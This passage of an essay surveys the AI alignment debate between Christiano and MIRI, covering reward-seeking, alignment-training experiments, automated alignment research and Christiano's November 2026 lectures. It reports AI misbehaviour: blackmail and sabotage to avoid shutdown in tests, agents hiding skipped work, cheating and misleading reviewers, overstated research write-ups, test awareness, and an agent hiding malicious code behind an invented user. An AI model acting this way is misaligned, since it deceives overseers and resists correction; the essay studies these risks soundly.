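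The simulations in *Physics of RL* are more elaborate but give a similar result. If reasoning about reward brings an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the local rules do, more variety makes it more common. Even if it starts out extremely rare, enough variety can let it overtake the local rules. The assumptions are strong, and the essay calls some of them unrealistic. For instance, the model assumes that getting better at a task does not help an AI that reasons about reward. One reader pointed out that thinking about the grader takes effort, so if it works only when the AI already has the local skill, training should favour the skill alone.

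On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research published a more general theory in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Teun van der Weij and his co-authors tested the framework on several training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

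Trying to do what the developers want, like seeking reward, is a strategy that works on almost every task, and it loses reward only where the grader is wrong. Training on varied tasks therefore favours a general motive over a collection of habits, and the quality of the grading helps determine which motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a large family of motives that do as well as possible in training. It is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because inoculation prompting lets a model with good motives score nearly as well as one that cheats. The prediction that varied training leads to reward-seeking still gives developers a strong reason to fix faulty graders before they add more tasks.

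### Alignment training that carries over

Developers also train models directly to behave well, which lets them test whether good behaviour spreads as bad behaviour does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had found in its own models. In fictional tests, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research, or framed somebody for a crime.

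The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented situations, much like the tests, in which the AI always resisted the temptation to misbehave. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they used the same situations but had the AI also explain its values in its answers, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Almost three times as much material of this kind lowered it to about 1 per cent. But training on situations so similar to the tests did little to improve the model's behaviour in separate, broader audits.

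Their best method used training data that was quite different from the tests. They trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. The AI in these conversations never has to resist a temptation itself and has no tools to act with. A model trained on about 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this material did as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of imitation test cases, and it did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

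In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, without any conversations about dilemmas. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the improvements persisted after later reinforcement learning.

These results also suggest where the blackmail came from. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether reinforcement learning had taught it, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversation. When the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it drew on what it had learned from human text about how AIs behave in such stories. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. On this account, the model was not seeking the grader's approval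 or pursuing a settled goal of its own.

Whether the improved models pursue the intended goal is less clear. A model that seeks approval could also pass these tests if it recognized them and guessed what its developers wanted. The models in the experiments could not have read about Anthropic's blackmail test, because their original training ended before it was published, but they may still have noticed that the situation looked staged. It is encouraging that training on such different material worked, because a model that had only learned which actions earn approval in the training examples would have no obvious reason to improve elsewhere.

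Lindsey, who like Kutasov works at Anthropic, is less encouraged. In December 2026 he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Their findings conflict less than they seem to, because training close to the blackmail test also changed behaviour narrowly. Some methods carry over well to other contexts, but developers mostly find out which by trying them.

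Other work confirms that the training examples alone do not settle what a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that each discussed a different specification of how an AI should behave, then gave both models identical alignment training. The two models came out with different values. This supports the claim that many goals fit the same training, which is the second step in the argument for unrelated goals. It also shows that developers, unlike dog breeders, can influence which goal is learned by explaining what the training is for.

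Unwanted traits can be hard to trace. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up from example answers written by another model, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in the same kind of fictional test. Removing the examples that showed a trait often failed to remove the trait. For some small sets of questions, dropping the questions from the training made no difference, but having a different model answer them did. The researchers still could not tell which features of the remaining examples carried the trait. This illustrates the staff member's point about tigers on a small scale, because the model learned the trait from something the filter did not detect.

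### Whether current models are aligned

Many people at AI companies think today's models are well aligned, meaning they really try to follow their instructions and their developers' guidelines. Leike has grown more optimistic, partly because simple methods had removed so much bad behaviour from earlier models.

A researcher who runs AI agents for long periods on difficult projects disagrees in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The judgement comes mostly from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. These models often stopped early and said they had finished. They skipped the hardest parts of a task, especially parts that no program could check, and left this out of their reports or mentioned it where readers would easily miss it. On very hard tasks they quite often cheated. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions,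 they usually admitted at once that they had not, which suggests the information was available to them all along.

Having another copy of the model review the work helped only partly. Agents sometimes gave reviewers instructions that led to gentle reviews, and some wrote reports so persuasive that a reviewer missed the kind of cheating it had been told to look for. Runs that cheated could look better than honest runs that achieved more.

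The researcher calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and blames training that rewards work for looking good when it is hard to check. They suspect a jumble of habits and excuses, and do not think the models have a coherent secret goal or are sabotaging anything on purpose. They had not seen Anthropic's models lie directly and with clear intent. This behaviour is much closer to seeking approval than to pursuing an unrelated goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly describes present misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like an effort to do well in training and tests.

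Even so, the researcher thinks that this kind of misalignment would end in catastrophe if nobody fixed it. A model that tries to look successful over longer and longer periods might eventually tamper with the evidence people use to judge it, as in Christiano's 2021 story. The same faulty rewards might also lead to deliberate scheming. Developers prefer training methods that produce models that behave well in use. A model that games its training but hides this everywhere else would satisfy them, and a model with a long-term goal of its own would have reason to do this.

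Some of the disagreement comes from what people use the models for. Someone who works closely with a model on ordinary programming will see few of these problems, because tests catch bad code and the user notices unfinished work. The Redwood researcher gave the agents large, vaguely specified tasks near the limit of their ability, and says that this makes misbehaviour more common and easier to see. The researcher estimated about a 70 per cent chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 per cent chance that they would almost disappear. But the researcher thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on work that is very hard to check, where experts often disagree about what a good answer is.

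## Can alignment be carried forward one step at a time?

Current models have faults, but they are still too weak to stop their developers from correcting them. Developers could therefore correct each generation and use it to help oversee the next, slightly more capable one. Christiano's programme depends on this continuing to work up to superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to fail, either because the first system in the series is already unsafe or because a later one changes too much at once.

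### A small gap at every step

In a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano accepted that people would lose if they had to deal with an arbitrarily powerful learned system, but he did not think they would have to. He argued that before anyone tries to make an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, people can make one with an IQ of 199. Gradient descent changes a model by small amounts, so its intelligence almost has to grow continuously, and the best aligned AI available should never be far behind the one in training. Developers would keep a system aligned as it grew, rather than having to align one that was already very powerful. He did not think this made the problem easy, but he thought Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism did not properly account for it.

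His Alignment Research Center now applies a similar idea within a single training run, in Winer's plan to track a network's structure as training adds it.

A small gap makes each overseer's job easier, but the result after many generations depends on what happens to the errors. Suppose each new model's values go wrong by an amount δ that its overseer fails to notice. If these errors simply add up, the hundredth model is off by 100δ. If each generation also corrects a fifth of the error it inherits, the total follows

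eₙ₊₁ = 0.8eₙ + δ

and never exceeds 5δ. But if each generation makes the inherited error a tenth worse, the 0.8 becomes 1.1, and the total reaches about 138,000δ.

Christiano hopes that errors will shrink from one generation of models to the next, because a corrigible model should help people find its faults and try to make its successor corrigible too. His critics expect errors to grow, because a capable model with slightly wrong goals has a reason to protect those goals. Either could happen even if the gap between generations is kept small.

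### Is the first system sound?

In the same exchange, Buck Shlegeris, who later worked with Christiano on the 2018 amplification experiments, guessed Yudkowsky would reply that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful, but that developers would never get that far. Even a rather stupid aligned AI would have to come from a learner so powerful that it may already produce unwanted goal-seekers. Yudkowsky had described this as a chicken-and-egg problem. To find a good model of complicated human judgements, a training process must be able to search among candidates as complex as people, so whatever it finds may be as intelligent as a person and have different goals. Shlegeris added that a long series of imitations would be too slow, and that somebody else would build the AI with an IQ of 200 directly.

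Christiano answered that the first step needs only a subhuman AI, like those that already existed, so anyone who thought it impossible should be able to name something that existing systems could not do, or could not be aligned to do. He thought AlphaGo Zero largely resolved the worry about speed, because it was the most impressive reinforcement learning system of its time and had learned through a sequence of steadily better players. Shlegeris, still speaking for Yudkowsky, replied that the neural networks of 2017 were too weak to help much with human work, and that the additions that would make them useful, such as attention, memory and planning, would also allow the unwanted goals to arise.

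Developers have since made most of those additions. Language models rely on attention, and when they work as agents they keep notes and plan over many steps. They can predict complicated human judgements well enough to help people supervise other models. Some have learned to cheat or to please their graders, but experiments on learned goals have not found the hostile and cunning goal-seekers that Yudkowsky expected from learners this powerful. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably pick Claude, but he was still very worried about future systems.

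However, Christiano's argument depends on the first system being aligned, and a model can be harmless just because it is weak. Anthropic judged in a risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. In an October 2026 review of the report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said its best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

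If METR is right, the good record of current models is weak evidence about the next ones, because further training will remove the weakness that has kept people safe. The record still shows that developers can get useful help from models of this level without first solving the whole alignment problem, which Yudkowsky, as Shlegeris presents him, had doubted.

### Capabilities that outrun alignment

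A sound first system would not be enough if a later one changed abruptly. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities would start to generalize very well far outside its training while its alignment would not. His main example is human evolution, which is also Yudkowsky's main evidence about learned goals. People reached the moon, although none of their ancestors survived by being good at rocket engineering. But when people became able to reason about genes, they did not start eating and having sex purely to leave more descendants.

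Soares explained the difference by comparing good thinking to arithmetic. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and get things done, because those lessons have a simple logical structure. Almost any training therefore pulls a system towards competence. But a competent system can pursue almost any goal, and Soares saw no similarly strong pull towards the goals its developers prefer.

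He illustrated this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, whose developers train an AI in games and simulations to pursue objectives stated in English. They also teach it to leave a game when certain characters ask it to, to avoid stripping Minecraft of its resources, and to answer moral questions correctly. Everything works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities begin to generalize. Its learned habit of not persuading itself that bad outcomes are unlikely carries over to new fields because it is part of thinking well, but its willingness to be shut down does not, because a better planner notices that it can achieve very little once switched off.

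People often objected to Soares that some larger organization would have a slightly weaker AI first, so no single system could leap ahead of everyone. He answered that the one known case of general intelligence produced a sharp change, since humans can travel far faster and higher than other animals and carry far more weight. The objectors replied that natural selection was an unintelligent trainer, or that the human advantage came from culture, which AI can already learn from, and Soares did not try to settle the point.

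*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. One reason is that wanting a good result usually takes less skill than achieving it. A person can want a patient to recover, and recognize a recovery, without knowing any medicine. A model trained on a great deal of human writing might similarly be able to identify what people would want in a strange situation long before it could achieve that. The review suggests that the two sides differ partly in how closely they imagine people supervising the AI, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

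But a model can know what people want without wanting it, so Soares said in advance that models that answer moral questions well would not reassure him. He pointed out that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this does not make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of its genes. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps so could an AI that passed certain levels of ability without the turn, though he could not say exactly which levels. He admitted that people who doubted his theory would probably go on doubting it until it was too late.

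The good behaviour of models in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against Soares, and it does not support him either. The speed of progress is easier to measure. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The acceleration is not a sudden jump, so it is compatible with Christiano's expectation of continuous growth, but it leaves developers less time to check each generation before the next arrives.

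### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that even gradual progress includes a step nobody can repeat, which is the first time people run an AI that could kill everyone if its alignment had failed. He called this the first critical try. In most sciences, researchers try something, watch it fail, and work out why. He thought alignment might be solvable in the same way if people had decades and could survive their mistakes. He accepted that they could learn from weaker systems first, but expected many of the methods that worked on those systems to fail on ones that could kill everyone.

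In a reply that June, Christiano accused him of conflating two claims. Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they cannot learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He argued that researchers can build small models of the failures they fear, set standards that nobody can yet meet for understanding networks, and work on open theoretical questions. He thought the lack of feedback made the problem much harder for institutions than for science. When a badly designed bridge falls down, its builders have to learn from the failure, but a company can keep building more powerful AI without solving alignment.

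The distinction weakens the argument that preparation is hopeless, but it leaves open how much of what researchers learn will carry over. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls an input dangerous if it puts the AI in a situation where it could successfully go rogue. Developers can train and test the AI on safe inputs, but its good behaviour has to carry over to the dangerous ones. Similarly, a bank can't be sure that a clerk who is honest with small sums on camera will stay honest when left alone in the vault.

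A bank could stage a fake opportunity to steal, and AI developers similarly test models in simulated situations. This works only if the model believes the simulation is real. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano telling an audience in November 2026 that "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested". He added that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. As models get better at this, these tests become less informative, which strengthens Yudkowsky's side of the argument.

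Christiano's small steps also help less here than elsewhere, because a small increase in ability can turn a takeover attempt that would certainly fail into one that would probably succeed. The first AI that could take over may be only slightly more capable than the last one that could not, so an overseer who understood the earlier model should understand most of the later one. But a model that had behaved well only because rebellion was hopeless would now have a reason to stop. The inductive argument withstands this objection only if the earlier models had good motives, so it still depends on whether overseers can check motives at all.

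### Leaving the research to AI

Some researchers hope that AI at roughly human level will do the alignment research needed for the later steps. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls the system they need an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he took from Leike. It safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and it should be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could solve the entire problem alone, they could also build this assistant and solve the rest faster. They might succeed with its help even if they could never succeed alone. Carlsmith also expects any AI that could seize control to be capable of such research, so somebody should have the necessary ability available before control is lost. They may still be unable to get the AI to do the research honestly and well.

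Whether alignment can be carried forward one step at a time depends on how well people can judge alignment research done with AI help. Some projects try to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats, and anyone can see whether it improved. Much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, where researchers argue about what a result means but can run another experiment to find out. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about both kinds. He is much less optimistic about what he calls conceptual research, which includes overall strategies, descriptions of possible threats and arguments that a system is safe. People can evaluate this work only by thinking and arguing about it, and their record in philosophy and politics suggests that they will keep disagreeing. His examples include the original papers on amplification and debate, so AI help would be hardest to judge on questions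 like the one that divides Christiano and MIRI.

Readers of conceptual work by human colleagues also rely on knowing that those colleagues were trying to be right. They usually know less about an AI's motives. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating experimental research first and using large amounts of it to improve methods for judging conceptual work, including scalable oversight and tools for looking inside models. The plan is sensible, but it depends on the assumption that experiments will produce methods that work on questions without clear answers. Leike's team spent much of 2025 looking for such methods and made little progress.

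The plan is harder still if the AIs doing the research secretly want power, because they might sabotage it or deliberately do less than they could. Carlsmith thinks developers might still get useful work from them if people could check that work very strictly and prevent the AIs from escaping or manipulating anyone. He says this should scare us, and that if it were ever necessary, developers should try to find a way to stop depending on such AIs as soon as possible.

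In 2026 tests, AI agents doing alignment research did well on problems where a score measured progress. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise ways to train out ten faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods worked better than those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with ideas from the human researchers did not improve the results. The result is strong, even though eight hours is a short time to invent a method. It applies to faults that existing benchmarks can measure. Chen and colleagues chose such faults partly for safety, because an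 error is less likely to get past a human judge when an objective score decides whether the fix worked.

Inventing something new proved much harder. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to find a training method that would match one humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The main test used models that had never seen the human paper. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported that the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2 per cent. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

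The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups, and Owen and Bye subtitled their article "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". For alignment research, the exaggeration may matter more than the low scores. A weak result does little harm if it is reported accurately, but developers who believed an exaggerated report could conclude that a dangerous model was safe.

In July, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on the whole research process, from question to finished paper. They gave a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The system had six days and $3,000 worth of computing for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged its work. According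 to a *Nature* article that the Chinese site 虎嗅网 republished as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), they gave the two results overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days, reviewed the literature competently, caught some of its own fabrications and did not cheat. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It narrowed its conclusions until they meant very little, and left much of its time and computing budget unused. Another system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in the same ways. Some outside experts thought tighter guidance could fix part of the problem.

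These tests were small, and newer models have replaced the ones they used. The results broadly fit Carlsmith's expectation that AI will do best where people can most easily check its work. They also suggest that AI may learn to improve measurable abilities before it can judge its own conclusions. If so, it will speed up the development of more capable models before it speeds up the harder parts of alignment research.

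The plan therefore needs time as well as capable researchers. Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) describes what safety-minded companies might do if governments cannot agree on a global pause. They would stop when they had built AI on the brink of superintelligence, use it for alignment research, and release a superintelligence just before a less careful rival caught up. A six-month lead would give them six months for the research. Alexander calls this strategy dangerous and would prefer the global pause, but finds it hard to think of a better plan if there is no pause. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) agrees that extra time remains extremely valuable even after AI can do the research, and lists the ability to hold development back among the things that safety depends on.

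### What Christiano said in November 2026

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety, in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and nobody can stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November, he gave further estimates for the coming year. His figures depend heavily on what developers do.

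| What might happen | Christiano's estimate | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover within three years | "something like a coin flip" | Development continues as fast as possible | Wells |
| AI takeover within one year | Nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent | None stated | Patel |
| AI takeover within one year | Significantly more than 10 per cent | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that slow them much | Patel |
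| Superintelligence within one year | About one in three | The present course continues without slowing | Patel |

He hoped that governments would slow development and so reduce the three-year risk, but expected it to remain exceptionally high even then.

One of his examples came from a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. In *‘Sock puppets’*, Field (2026) reports that a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site to complete its task. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid what it had done and invented a second user to vouch for the code. Field also reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton regard training on human feedback as a temporary measure and not a cure.

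In the lectures, Christiano said that developers should probably slow down immediately, until they had the means to slow down later if necessary. Gibbs quotes him as saying this meant "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models", rather than abandoning AI. He feared that AI might go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and that "our brakes are not good enough". In the interview, he said that the leading companies' security was too weak. If one of them built a very powerful AI and held it back for safety, somebody might steal the system or the methods behind it. He also doubted that companies and governments would notice problems in time.

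Two views that people attribute to Christiano come from Patel's introduction to the interview, not from a quotation. Patel writes that Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. He also writes that Christiano gives no current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to find the solution while they are rapidly improving one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also understood him to be calling for a pause in frontier algorithmic progress.

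This concedes a large part of the critics' case. Christiano now agrees that the danger is severe and near, that existing methods may well fail, and that developers should slow down. But he had never thought the problem was solved. In a 2016 essay, reprinted on its tenth anniversary in *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026), he considered powerful AI built with familiar techniques and wrote, "I think we wouldn't know how to align such an AGI". He saw this as a reason to start work on that case at once. The biggest change in his view is how soon he expects such AI.

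He has not conceded that the approach was a mistake. The view Patel reports is about each method alone, and developers can use several. If four independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of working, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one worked. The true chance would be lower, because the methods would often fail for the same reasons and people would also have to know which one to trust. His reasons for slowing down also don't imply that working out foundations first would have gone better. Poor security and too little time would threaten a principled design as well, and a series of small steps can fail because nobody had time to check them, even if each could have been made safe.

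MIRI can fairly answer that it predicted this outcome, in which very capable AI is close and nobody has a method to rely on. Both sides now want development to slow, but they would resume it under different conditions. MIRI's leaders want a halt until much more intelligent people can attempt alignment, which could take generations. The pause Patel describes would last until companies could keep their most powerful systems from being stolen, so that the companies could still stop if those systems began to go wrong.
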